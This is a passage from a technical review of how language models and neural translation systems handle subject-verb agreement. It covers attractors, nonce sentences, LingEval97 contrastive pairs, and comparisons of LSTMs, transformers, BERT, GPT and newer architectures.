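Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, combined the templates with nonce sentences. BERT had done fairly well on Gulordava and colleagues' nonce sentences in earlier work, but those results mixed different constructions. Lasri and colleagues generated 10,000 meaningless sentences for each template, such as "the gift in the origins reflects". They made every noun between the subject and the verb an attractor.

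BERT still did well on nonsense sentences from most templates without an attractor. The exception was the pattern in "the boy knows the girls play", where BERT may have taken the second noun as the start of an object, as in "the boy knows the mathematics lessons". When the researchers added "that" after the first verb, BERT succeeded on the nonsense version too. On templates with an attractor, its accuracy fell close to 50 percent, the level of guessing, although it had done well on meaningful sentences with the same structure.

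Lasri and colleagues replaced one word at a time in real sentences from Wikipedia to find out which words mattered. Replacing the subject had little effect, as did replacing the attractor in most cases. Replacing the verb under test, or words just before it, could reduce accuracy a lot. In a sentence like "the cat that chases the mice runs", the words just before "runs" belong to the relative clause and shouldn't affect the choice between "runs" and "run".

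BERT also often did better on sentences from Wikipedia, which was part of its training text, than on the meaningful sentences that Marvin and Linzen constructed. Lasri and colleagues infer that BERT had memorised some word sequences and partly relied on them for agreement. They did not test people on their nonce sentences, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from a weakness of BERT and how much from sentences that would confuse anyone. They also point out that some linguists think human grammar is partly tied to particular words.

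### Shortcuts at different stages of training

A network may rely on a shortcut early in training and abandon it later. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested this on PolyPythia, an existing set of small transformers with public copies from many points during training. The models have 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size.

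Between "is" and "are", the models at first chose "is", the more frequent form, almost every time. They then became sensitive to the noun just before the verb. The table shows the results of strictly following each pattern.

| Words before the verb | Correct | More frequent form | Agree with preceding noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | is | is | is |
| The athlete near the bikes | is | is | are (wrong) |
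| The athletes near the bike | are | is (wrong) | is (wrong) |
| The athletes near the bikes | are | is (wrong) | are |

Both habits give 50 percent accuracy across the four cases, so a model could switch from one to the other without changing its average score. Michaelov and Arnett saw the switch only because they followed each case separately. Accuracy fell sharply for "the athlete near the bikes" around the point where it rose for "the athletes near the bikes". After that, accuracy improved in all four cases.

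With most other verbs, the models at first preferred the plural, because a form like "admire" is more common than "admires". The later stages were similar. When the model processed a verb's singular form as two pieces, the change came later in training. This delay would make sense if models learn to use one preceding word, then two, then longer sequences.

The LSTM's errors on relative clauses fit a mixture of the same two tendencies, a preference for one verb form and agreement with the nearest noun. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the models learn a general rule in the last stage or just use longer and longer word sequences, which would be enough for most sentences because subjects and verbs are usually close together.

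### Invented nouns

The clearest way to rule out memorised word pairs is to test a noun that is new to the model. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught the made-up words "wug" and "wugs" to the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a transformer that processes both images and text. The models received each new word as a single unit, so they couldn't use the final "s" to identify the plural. The researchers trained only the vectors for the two new words, so any ability to make verbs agree with them had to come from what the models had already learned.

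In one condition, the models were trained on text that showed whether a word was singular or plural, such as "several wugs". In the other, they saw a picture of one or two imaginary creatures with a caption such as "look at the wug" or "look at the wugs". The captions differed only in the noun, so only the picture showed the noun's number. Each condition had 30 training examples.

The researchers then tested the models on 700 sentence pairs for each number of attractors from zero to three. The sentences had the form "the tiny wugs near the lamp jump", with more phrases like "near the lamp" for more attractors. Accuracy fell as attractors were added and was lower than with real nouns, but it always stayed above chance, whether the models had learned the nouns from text or from pictures. After learning from pictures, the smaller model was 74.4 percent accurate overall, compared with 67.4 percent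 with pictures of a different creature and 69.5 percent with pictures of pink blobs.

Memorised combinations can't explain this result, because "wugs" had never appeared in training with any of the test verbs, and in the picture condition it hadn't appeared with words like "these" or "are" either. The models must have linked the new noun to a general category of singular or plural that also affects the verb. Accuracy may have been lower because 30 examples weren't enough for the models to learn whether a noun was singular or plural, not because the rule is weaker for new nouns.

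The test doesn't show how the models found the subject. The subject was the first noun in every test sentence, so a model that always agreed with the first noun would get them all right. The drop in accuracy with more attractors suggests that the models didn't follow this rule strictly, but they could still have used position as one clue among several. The sentences also had no relative clauses, which had been hardest for the LSTM, and the verbs were real ones from the training data. Hobbs and McCoy put the subject between two attractors and used word combinations that weren't in their training data, but only in a language with four sentence patterns.

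## How was the test carried over to machine translation?

A translation system also has to make verbs agree, but unlike a language model, it has a source sentence that shows what its output should mean. Sennrich (2016) adapted the comparison of right and wrong verb forms to translation from English into German in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, published in its final form in 2017. The paper responded to other researchers' claim that translation systems that write one letter at a time produce coherent long sentences. They based this claim on the systems' BLEU scores, which matched those of systems with larger units, but Sennrich doubted that BLEU could show this.

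### What BLEU misses

BLEU is the usual automatic measure of translation quality. It counts how many of the word sequences in a system's output, usually one to four words long, also occur in a human translation, called the reference. In Sennrich's example, the English is "that the plan will be approved" and the reference is "dass der Plan verabschiedet wird". The table shows the matches for two other translations. The first has the plural verb "werden" after a singular subject, and the second is correct but uses a synonym for "approved".

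| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dass der Plan verabschiedet werden (wrong) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| dass der Plan angenommen wird (correct) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

BLEU can penalise a synonym more than a grammatical error. It compares sequences of at most four words, so it cannot measure whether a subject and verb agree when more than two words separate them.

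Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, measured how far BLEU and grammar can diverge. They had three people judge translations of 108 difficult English sentences into French. The better of two older systems scored 2.3 BLEU points higher than the other, but did only one percentage point better on the difficult sentences. A neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points higher than the better older system, but did 21 percentage points better on those sentences.

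### Scoring a translation that someone else wrote

A neural translation model has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the German one. At each step the decoder gives every item in its vocabulary a probability, based on the English sentence and the German words so far. To translate, the system searches for a probable sequence. To score an existing translation, researchers feed its words to the decoder one at a time and record the probability of each. Scoring didn't work well with older phrase-based systems, which assemble translations from stored phrases, because they often couldn't produce the human translation at all.

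For a source sentence X and a translation Y with |Y| symbols, the score is

score(Y | X) = (1/|Y|) Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The table applies this to the example with made-up probabilities.

| Next German word | With "wird" | With "werden" |
|---|---|---|
| dass | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| der | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| verabschiedet | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| wird / werden | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Score | −0.82 | −1.21 |

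The sentence with "wird" has the higher score, so the model passes. The English verb "will" has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the model has to get the number from "plan" or "Plan".

Dividing a translation's log probability by its length keeps long translations from scoring worse just because they are long, but it also slightly favours the longer verb form, which in German is usually the plural. The correct sentence, with "wird", has 32 letters and spaces, and the wrong one, with "werden", has 34. If their total log probabilities were −20 and −21, the correct sentence would be more probable, but the wrong one would have the better average, −0.618 against −0.625. The effect shrinks in longer sentences and matters only when the two forms are almost equally probable.

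### Building LingEval97

Sennrich's test set, LingEval97, contains about 97,000 contrastive translation pairs. Each pair has a correct human translation and a copy with one error. The pairs come from 22,191 sentences in the news test sets of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. In 35,105 pairs, the error is a verb with the wrong number. Other pairs have an article of the wrong gender, the wrong verb particle, an added or missing negation, or a misspelled name.

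A program inserted all the errors in LingEval97, using a parser to find subjects and verbs and a dictionary of word forms to switch the verb's number. As in the 2016 study, a parsing mistake can make the recorded distance between subject and verb wrong but shouldn't change which sentence is correct. LingEval97 doesn't count attractors, and longer gaps have room for more nouns, so a drop in accuracy with distance could come from the distance itself or from attractors.

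### Subwords and characters

Sennrich trained three recurrent translation systems on the same English-German texts. The systems used GRUs, which are similar to LSTMs but simpler. The first read and wrote subwords, which are whole words or frequent pieces of words, and had a German vocabulary of about 91,000 subwords. The second read subwords but wrote characters, and the third used characters for both languages. All figures in the table are accuracies in percent, except the BLEU scores.

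| Measure | Subword to subword | Subword to character | Character to character |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 2016 news test | 26.7 | 26.0 | 26.2 |
| Subject-verb agreement, all pairs | 93.4 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| Subject and verb adjacent | 95.2 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| More than 15 words apart | 90.7 | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| Spelling of unseen names | 96.1 | 98.6 | 98.3 |

The three systems had similar BLEU scores and did about equally well when the verb was next to its subject. When the verb was far from its subject, the subword system's error rate rose from 4.8 to 9.3 percent, and the pure character system's rose from 5.5 to 17.7 percent. The character system probably did worse because, as in character-level language models, far more steps separate the subject from the verb.

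Most of the difficulty seems to come from producing output in characters, because the two systems that did so had almost the same overall accuracy despite taking different units as input. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the subword system also had a different decoder and a larger encoder. Character systems were better at names they hadn't seen in training, and Sennrich described the choice of unit as a trade-off between handling new words and producing grammatical sentences.

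The winning system from WMT's 2016 competition, which combined several subword models, got 96.6 percent of the agreement pairs right. Its BLEU score was much higher too, at 34.2.

### The human ceiling and "sie"

Sennrich put the human ceiling for subject-verb agreement at 99.8 percent. The figure is based on 20 pairs that the best system had got wrong, not on an ordinary sample. A person tried to pick the correct sentence in each pair, and undecidable pairs counted as failures. The system failed on 3.4 percent of all pairs, so a single failure by the person would imply that about 0.17 percent of all pairs have no clear answer, which matches the published ceiling. Nearly all of the systems' errors were therefore real. Some of the unclear pairs were caused by mistakes in the human translations.

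The pronoun "sie" causes a different problem because it can mean either "she" or "they". "Sie schläft" means "she sleeps" and "sie schlafen" means "they sleep". Changing the verb's number therefore produces a grammatical sentence with a different meaning, and only the English source shows which is right. Sennrich reported results for 2,520 such pairs separately. The three systems got about 87 percent right and the competition winner 90 percent, well below their overall accuracy on agreement. An error on these pairs is a mistranslation and doesn't show whether the model can make a German verb agree with its subject.

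### What a model prefers and what it writes

A system's own translation may differ from both sentences in a contrastive pair. The system can therefore prefer the correct sentence and still make an agreement error when it translates, or prefer the wrong one and translate correctly. Sennrich illustrated this with three cases in which the character system preferred the wrong verb. Cost is the negative of the score, so a lower cost is better.

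| English source | Correct / wrong verb | Cost, correct | Cost, wrong | Cost, own translation | Its own translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Swedish league which is not the same level | hat / haben | 0.149 | 0.137 | 0.090 | Also has a plural verb |
| the comedy show that taught us serious lessons | erteilt / erteilen | 0.276 | 0.262 | 0.129 | Has no verb for "taught" |
| Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities | hatte / hatten | 0.551 | 0.507 | 0.046 | Correct |

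The wrong verb is one or two letters longer in each case, but dividing by length can't explain these preferences, because it would lower the loss by about 2 percent at most, and the losses differ by 5 to 8 percent.

In the comedy sentence, two plural nouns, "Lektionen" (lessons) and "Männerfreundschaften" (male friendships), stand between the singular subject and its verb, so the error looks like ordinary attraction. In the football sentence, the human translator put the object first, as German allows: "Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatte Robert Lewandowski". The model scored a plural verb higher, which would agree with "Gelegenheiten" (opportunities). When it translated freely, it put Lewandowski first and got the verb right. Sennrich accepted that one could call this a false alarm, but noted that some applications need good scores for translations the system wouldn't choose itself,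 such as a program that completes a sentence begun by a human translator.

Isabelle and colleagues avoided the problem by judging only the translations the systems produced. In "the repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the English verb "should" doesn't show number, but the French verb must be plural to agree with "calls". A phrase-based system produced the singular "aurait", apparently making the verb agree with "mother", while their own neural system and Google's both produced plural verbs. Isabelle and colleagues tested only three sentences of this kind, and the phrase-based system got all three wrong while both neural systems got them right.

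Judging output has its own weakness, because a system can turn a plural subject into a singular one. For "their repeated failures to report the problem", Google's system produced the singular "leur échec répété" with a singular verb, which the judges counted as correct agreement. This method also requires human judges, whereas a program can score tens of thousands of contrastive pairs.

### Replacing the human translations

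Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, tested how badly contrastive pairs can mislead. They chose errors that English-German systems almost never make, such as replacing a noun with "Ding" ("thing"). A small transformer preferred the correct sentence in only 94.7 percent of these pairs, so the test overstated how often it wrongly writes "Ding".

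One of their examples shows the cause. For "the committee wanted to vote on the appointment", the human translator had used the uncommon word "Personalie" for "appointment". The full human translation scored −3.61, and the version with "Ding" scored −2.34. The model's own translation, with the ordinary word "Ernennung", scored −0.09. The model was very unlikely to produce either of the first two translations, and it gave the higher score to the one without the rare word.

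Vamvas and Sennrich measured this mismatch as the average difference between the score of a system's own translation Ŷ and the better score in the pair:

discrepancy = (1/n) Σ [score(Ŷ) − max(score(correct), score(wrong))]

To reduce it, they translated the source sentences with commercial systems and inserted the errors into the translations. The table gives the accuracy of three systems on subject-verb agreement.

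| System | Human translations | Machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Small transformer trained on the large one's output | 91.4% | 97.9% |
| Strong combination of several models | 98.7% | 99.8% |

For the first two systems, about three quarters of the apparent agreement errors disappeared. The small transformer gained most, probably because it was trained only on another model's translations, so the style of human translators was new to it. The 2016 results for recurrent systems may also overstate agreement errors, since they too rest on human translations, but nobody has rescored those systems in this way.

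Some of the improvement may come from easier sentences. The new set has 6,701 agreement pairs, while the version based on human translations has 31,978. It is smaller because the researchers kept a machine translation only if a program could check the relevant words against the human one. Machine translations may also avoid difficult constructions, as the character system did with Lewandowski. Vamvas and Sennrich considered this bias desirable because they wanted to predict what systems produce. They recommend human translations for testing how a model handles unlikely text, which they also see as the purpose of the nonce sentences of Gulordava and colleagues.

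### LingEval97 and transformers

Researchers later used LingEval97 to compare translation architectures, including recurrent networks and transformers, and to test changes to the transformer. In a transformer, each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on every other word. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) replaced seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer with fixed patterns, such as attending to the previous word. This change could plausibly damage agreement over long distances.

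Raganato and colleagues replaced all but one of the attention heads in each encoder layer with fixed patterns. With six encoder and six decoder layers, this made no visible difference to agreement accuracy at any distance between subject and verb, even when they also switched off the remaining learned head. With a single decoder layer, switching off that head clearly reduced accuracy. They attribute the drop to a general loss of translation quality and think a deeper decoder can make up for a weaker encoder. This is plausible for agreement, because the decoder has already produced the German subject when it reaches a later verb and can use it directly.

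In *Learning Source Phrase Representations for Neural Machine Translation*, Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020) instead enriched the encoder by splitting the English sentence into chunks of three to eight units and computing a vector for each. The transformer could attend to these vectors as well as to single words. This improved agreement accuracy when the subject and verb were far apart, most clearly at distances of more than ten words, where a smaller transformer with chunk vectors did better than a standard one with many more parameters.

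The chunks depend only on length, so they can split a grammatical phrase. When Xu and colleagues used phrases from a parser instead, BLEU rose by only 0.09 points more than with the chunks. They attribute the improvement to the shorter sequence, which would also fit the advantage of subwords over characters. But they didn't report agreement results for the parser's phrases, and BLEU is a poor measure of agreement.

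### Translation by large language models

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 tests whether large language models get subject-verb number right when they translate. The closest tests examine related kinds of agreement or a different question. One likely reason is that contrastive scoring requires the probability a model gives to a supplied translation, which companies often don't let outsiders see. Current test sets at WMT instead consist of source sentences and a method for judging the output.

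Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, used hand-written rules and human judges to check ten systems, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3, on 465 difficult items. None of the 13 categories tests verb number on its own. The closest is "non-verbal agreement", which covers matters such as pronouns and has only 39 items. The systems averaged 94.4 percent on it.

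An earlier edition of the test also covered German. In *Investigating the Linguistic Performance of Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 both scored 99.0 percent on non-verbal agreement in German. One Russian error involved verb agreement, though in gender rather than number. A language model translated "the police officer was pregnant" with a masculine noun and verb but a feminine adjective.

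*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on translation and on spotting grammatical errors in 30 languages. Models that translated competently were often close to chance at spotting the errors, and they tended to accept ungrammatical sentences. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Burkert and colleagues chose sentences because they were hard for leading models, and the errors weren't limited to agreement. They also asked the models to judge the sentences, whereas Sennrich compared probabilities, so a model could fail their test and still give "wird" a higher probability than "werden".

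## Do transformers and newer architectures do better?

Within a few years of the 2016 study, transformers had replaced recurrent networks in translation and most language modelling. In an early comparison on the 2016 data, however, the LSTM did better than the transformer, even though the transformer's design had given researchers a reason to expect better agreement over long distances.

### The path-length argument

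A recurrent network passes information from each word to the next, so the number of "keys" has to survive an update at every word before it can affect the verb. A transformer has no such chain. Each position takes a weighted average over all the words it has access to:

oᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from word j. A softmax computes the weights αᵢⱼ from a score for each pair of positions, so they are positive and add up to 1. Each attention head has its own weights, so a layer with several heads can take different averages at once.

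Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, compare how many steps information takes to cross n positions. It takes n steps in a recurrent network and one step with self-attention. In a convolutional network that combines k neighbouring words in each layer, it takes n/(k − 1) steps, rounded up. The table applies these formulas to three familiar examples.

| Words before the verb | Positions from subject to verb | Recurrent | Convolutional, k = 3 | Self-attention |
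|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The roses in the vase by the door | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| The ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive | 12 | 12 | 6 | 1 |

In 2017, Gehring and colleagues built a convolutional translation system, and Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer. Both groups argued that networks learn a dependency between two words more easily when the path between them through the network is shorter. If they were right, transformers should handle distant subjects best and recurrent networks worst.

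A short path helps with memory, but it doesn't show which noun is the subject. Suppose the vectors in one head carry +1 for a plural noun, −1 for a singular noun and 0 for anything else. If the head gives "keys" a weight of 0.7 and "cabinet" 0.2, the average is +0.5, which favours "are". If the weights are 0.3 and 0.6, the average is −0.3, which favours "is". The head needs information about syntax to give the subject more weight, just as an LSTM needs it to keep its input gate shut for "cabinet".

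### The LSTM wins on the 2016 data

Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the 2016 agreement problems. They kept the original vocabulary and trained on the same small share of the data, using two of the original objectives, language modelling and number prediction. They tuned each architecture, trying two to four layers, up to 512 hidden units and, for the transformer, two or four attention heads.

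The LSTM and the transformer both did well, but the LSTM was more accurate under both objectives, and its lead widened as distance and the number of attractors grew. The LSTM was also a slightly better language model, with a perplexity of 67.06 against the transformer's 69.14.

Tran and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's limited memory may be an advantage, because having to compress everything it has read into a single vector may force the LSTM to learn the structure of the sentence. They found some support in a second task, predicting the logical relation between two formulas in an artificial language. When they trained the LSTM and the transformer only on formulas with up to six logical operators, the LSTM did better on longer ones. When the training data included all lengths, the two did about equally well.

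They also examined the attention weights of the transformer trained on number prediction, using only the problems it got right. Some heads in the upper layers often gave the subject more weight than any other word, but they did so less often as the distance between subject and verb grew, even though a one-step path to the subject was always available.

They also found that training on language modelling gave higher accuracy than training on number prediction, the reverse of the 2016 result. They thought this might be due to better optimisation and to using the same weights for the word embeddings and the output layer, but did not investigate further.

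### No clear winner in translation

Tang and colleagues tested the path-length argument on the agreement pairs in LingEval97, the set of correct and altered German translations. They trained eight-layer recurrent, convolutional and transformer systems with the same software on about 5.9 million sentence pairs. They also trained a stronger recurrent system with different software. The table gives accuracy when more than ten words separated the subject from the verb.

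| System | Agreement accuracy | BLEU, 2017 news test |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 95.1% | 25.1 |
| Stronger recurrent | 96.3% | 26.1 |
| Convolutional | 84.9% | 25.2 |
| Transformer | 97.1% | 27.5 |

The transformer had the highest average accuracy, but it beat the stronger recurrent system only at distances of 11 and 12 words. From 13 words on, the recurrent system did as well or better. If the transformer's shorter paths between words were helping, its advantage should have grown with distance.

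The convolutional system is stronger evidence against the argument. Its paths were shorter than the recurrent system's, but it made three times as many errors. Limited reach was part of the problem, since eight layers with k = 3 cover only 16 positions. Raising k to 7 increased accuracy to 91.3 percent. But the original system also did worse than the recurrent one at distances within its reach, so reach can't be the whole explanation.

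The three systems differed in more than their path lengths. For example, a transformer has several layers of attention between encoder and decoder, and extra processing after each attention step. After publication, Tang and colleagues therefore retrained all three systems, making these features as similar as possible. The recurrent system scored 96.9 percent, the convolutional one 85.0 and the transformer 96.6.

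They did find that transformers were clearly better at translating ambiguous words. When translating from German into English, the original transformer chose the right meaning 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.0 percent for the recurrent system. Better handling of word meaning could explain much of the transformer's higher BLEU score.

### Was the number of attention heads to blame?

Tang and colleagues then tried to find out why Tran and colleagues had found transformers weaker. They cut the training data to about 135,000 sentence pairs, close to the amount in the earlier experiment, and copied its main settings, including smaller networks. They varied the number of attention heads and again measured accuracy when the subject and verb were more than ten words apart.

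| System | Agreement accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recurrent | 77.7% |
| Transformer, 2 heads | 71.9% |
| Transformer, 4 heads | 73.8% |
| Transformer, 8 heads | 75.3% |

Increasing the number of attention heads from two to eight closed more than half of the gap, with little effect on BLEU. The weights in each head add up to 1, so with few heads, the weight on nearby words can leave little for a distant subject. With more heads, a layer can use both the nearby words and the subject. On this reading, the transformers in the earlier experiment did worse because they had at most four heads, not because they lacked recurrence.

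Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a replication. The earlier networks predicted English verbs from the words before them. The translation systems also had the complete English source sentence, and they had to score one German translation above another. Rerunning the English test with eight attention heads would have been a direct check.

The number of heads doesn't account for the whole difference either, since the transformer still trailed by 2.4 points with eight heads. It also trailed by 2.7 points when the researchers reduced the training data but kept their original, larger networks, although they considered the two models' results similar. It had led by 2 points with 5.9 million sentence pairs, so transformers may need more data to learn agreement.

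Raganato and colleagues' later success with fixed encoder heads doesn't contradict the finding about the number of heads, because they didn't change the decoder's heads.

### BERT and the words after the verb

*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) reports that BERT does well on agreement. Goldberg, a co-author of the 2016 study, had expected it to do badly because it relies on attention and has little built-in information about word order.

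BERT fills in blanks using the words on both sides, so Goldberg gave it the whole sentence with the verb hidden, rather than only the words before the verb. He compared its scores for the singular and plural forms. One sentence was about "several herbs, including peppermint and caraway," and BERT scored "have" and "has" before "anti-dyspeptic effects".

Words after the verb can reveal whether it should be singular or plural. In "the keys to the cabinet ___ useful tools", the plural "tools" points to "are", so Goldberg dropped sentences with "is" and "are". Other clues may remain, such as "its" in "the dog near the cats ___ its tail". Goldberg also dropped verbs that BERT's vocabulary splits into pieces, because the blank has room for only one piece.

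*Some additional experiments extending the tech report "Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities"* (Wolf, 2019) repeated the test with only the words before the verb. It also tested OpenAI's first GPT model, which reads from left to right and is about the same size as the smaller version of BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows the 350-unit LSTM language model from Kuncoro and colleagues, who tested it on a larger set of sentences that included "is" and "are".

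| Attractors | Sentences for BERT and GPT | BERT-Base, whole sentence | BERT-Base, words before verb | GPT, words before verb | LSTM, words before verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,031 | 97 | 82 | 82 | 97 |
| 2 | 4,414 | 97 | 82 | 77 | 94 |
| 3 | 946 | 96 | 82 | 71 | 90 |
| 4 | 254 | 97 | 82 | 70 | 86 |

Attractors had almost no effect on BERT when it was given the whole sentence. But Goldberg warns against comparing these scores directly with earlier ones. BERT was given more of each sentence, tested on a different selection of verbs and trained on much more text, including Wikipedia, the source of the test sentences.

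Without the words after the verb, BERT's error rate rose from 3 to 18 percent. Part of the increase may come from the unfamiliar format, since BERT had trained on complete sentences. The format suited GPT, which had trained to predict the next word, but its accuracy fell steadily as attractors were added. GPT did worse than the much smaller LSTM, though the LSTM had the advantage of training on the same kind of text as the test, while GPT had trained only on books.

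Wolf noticed that GPT's pattern of errors resembled that of LSTMs. BERT's strong results were therefore probably due more to its training on the words on both sides of a blank, or its access to both sides during the test, than to self-attention.

Transformers had a clearer advantage over the LSTM on the template sentences from Marvin and Linzen. The next table gives accuracy in percent. The LSTM and GPT scores take the words after the verb into account.

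| Between subject and verb | LSTM | GPT | BERT-Base, words before verb | BERT-Base, whole sentence | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 57 | 75 | 78 | 85 | 85 |
| Relative clause, "that love the skater" | 56 | 69 | 83 | 84 | 88 |
| Relative clause, "that the parents love" | 50 | 75 | 85 | 89 | 85 |
| Relative clause, "the parents love" | 52 | 73 | 83 | 86 | 82 |

Here BERT did well even without the words after the verb, so those words can't explain all of its success. The comparison with the LSTM still somewhat favors the transformers, because Goldberg and Wolf had to leave out "swims", a verb on which the LSTM did especially poorly.

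On the nonce sentences from Gulordava and colleagues, only some of the transformers beat the original LSTM, which scored 74 percent. BERT-Base scored 83 percent when it was given the whole sentence, and GPT scored 73 percent when it was given only the words before the verb. The larger version of BERT scored 80 percent, and it also did worse than BERT-Base on several of the template constructions.

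### Nested clauses

Sentences with two subjects and two verbs are harder, especially when something separates both pairs. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, compared two kinds:

- Short: "The keys that the man holds are ..."
- Long: "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ..."

In both versions, "are" agrees with "keys" and "holds" agrees with "man". The long version adds three words between "man" and "holds". In English, the researchers tested four sizes of GPT-2, two versions of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) and Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM.

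On the short sentences, the GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds". On the outer verb, the largest GPT-2 model was also close to perfect, the others had error rates of at most 20 percent, and the LSTM's error rate was above 20 percent. On the long sentences, accuracy on the inner verb fell sharply for some combinations of singular and plural nouns. The table shows how two simple rules would handle four of the eight combinations.

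| Words before the inner verb | Correct | Nearest noun | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys that the man near the cabinets | holds | hold (wrong) | hold (wrong) |
| The key that the men near the cabinet | hold | holds (wrong) | holds (wrong) |
| The keys that the man near the cabinet | holds | holds | hold (wrong) |
| The key that the man near the cabinets | holds | hold (wrong) | holds |

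All the GPT-2 models fell below chance in the first row, and RoBERTa and the LSTM fell below chance in the first two rows. In these rows, both other nouns match the wrong verb, so a model that relied on either rule, or a mixture of the two, would usually be wrong. The GPT-2 models also tended to choose plural verbs, which would help them in the second row and hurt them in the first.

The GPT-2 models and the LSTM stayed above chance on the outer verb, although it is further from its subject, so nesting caused more trouble than distance. Lakretz and colleagues describe the transformers' handling of syntax as brittle because three extra words could lower their accuracy from almost perfect to below chance. In an earlier experiment, people scored above chance on the same inner verbs.

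Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes Lampinen's 2024 objection that people in these experiments receive instructions before they start, but the models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen first gave either two or eight example sentences to two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

According to Lappin, the smaller model matched people when given two examples, and beat them on the more complex nested sentences. The larger model beat people on almost all of them, and eight examples improved both models significantly. Lampinen also pointed out that two examples contain less information than the instructions people get.

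Two sentences are far too few to teach a model English agreement, so Chinchilla must have learned most of what it needed during training. The examples could still have helped in a narrow way, by showing that a nested clause with its own verb was coming. Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2, so its success doesn't show that GPT-2 would have passed with examples.

Michaelov and Arnett draw a less favourable conclusion from Lampinen's work, citing it as evidence that even large models often fail at harder grammatical tasks. They suggest that models may learn increasingly complex heuristics instead of a fully general rule.

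The two experiments partly test different things. Lampinen's is the fairer comparison with people, because both the people and the models get some preparation. The test by Lakretz and colleagues better shows what a model does when such a sentence appears in ordinary text, with no examples before it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles from before August 2025 on transformers' knowledge of syntax. Twenty-five of them reported scores on BLiMP, a widely used collection of English minimal pairs on which guessing would score 50 percent. Median accuracy was above 85 percent in every agreement category, but below 75 percent for several phenomena that depend more on meaning, such as the use of quantifiers.

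Larger models and models trained on more text generally scored higher. Models that read in both directions tended to beat left-to-right models, as BERT had beaten GPT on the 2016 sentences. Models that did well on one part of grammar also tended to do well on others, which Graichen and colleagues see as a sign of general syntactic ability.

The review can't show whether transformers do better than LSTMs, because it leaves out recurrent networks. BERT and its variants supply 58 percent of its results, so it also reflects older models. The BLiMP scores combine easy and hard sentences, and Michaelov and Arnett point out that a 5-gram model scores well above chance on some parts of the benchmark.

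They also note that people now almost take for granted that language models write grammatical text. This may be why recent tests with attractors tend to use small models. The Qwen3-VL models that Studdiford and Misra tested had at most 4 billion parameters. Michaelov and Arnett tested even smaller models, and found that the larger ones among them learned agreement faster and more completely.

Some researchers use agreement to test new kinds of attention. *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) compares ordinary attention with a version based on coupled oscillators, in small two-layer transformers trained on 40,000 artificial sentences such as "the keys on the table are". On sentences with an attractor, the oscillator version averaged 95.8 percent and the ordinary one 90.8 percent. The reported spreads were 5.4 and 9.3 points, so the difference could easily be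 chance. These sentences were also no harder than the rest, which suggests that the templates were too simple to test syntax.

State-space models would be a more informative comparison. Like an LSTM, they carry a fixed-size state from word to word, but they train efficiently on large amounts of text. Testing them against transformers trained on the same text would help separate the effect of recurrence from that of scale.

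### A diffusion model and a change of subject

A diffusion language model starts with random noise at every position and gradually turns all of it into words, instead of writing from left to right. Wald (2026), in *Learning from Context*, studied a version in which the vector at each position drifts towards a word and sometimes jumps straight to one.

During training, the model predicts each word from a noisy version of the text. The noisy vector at a position often reveals which word belongs there, so the model can predict the word without learning how words depend on each other. Wald compared an unrestricted model with a "leave-one-out" model, which predicts each word only from the other positions. Both were small transformers with about 116 million parameters, and Wald trained each only once.

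To test agreement, Wald changed only the subject's number, for example from "key" to "keys" in "the key near the cabinets is still here". The noisy vector for "is" stayed the same. To pass, a model had to prefer "is" with the singular subject and "are" with the plural. Wald used 800 sentence templates, each with two samples of noise. The table gives results for the lowest of the four noise levels.

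| Measure | Leave-one-out | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Original subject, noisy vector favours the correct verb | 84.1% | 100% |
| Original subject, noisy vector favours the wrong verb | 84.1% | 0% |
| Original subject, noisy vector favours neither | 84.1% | 49.8% |
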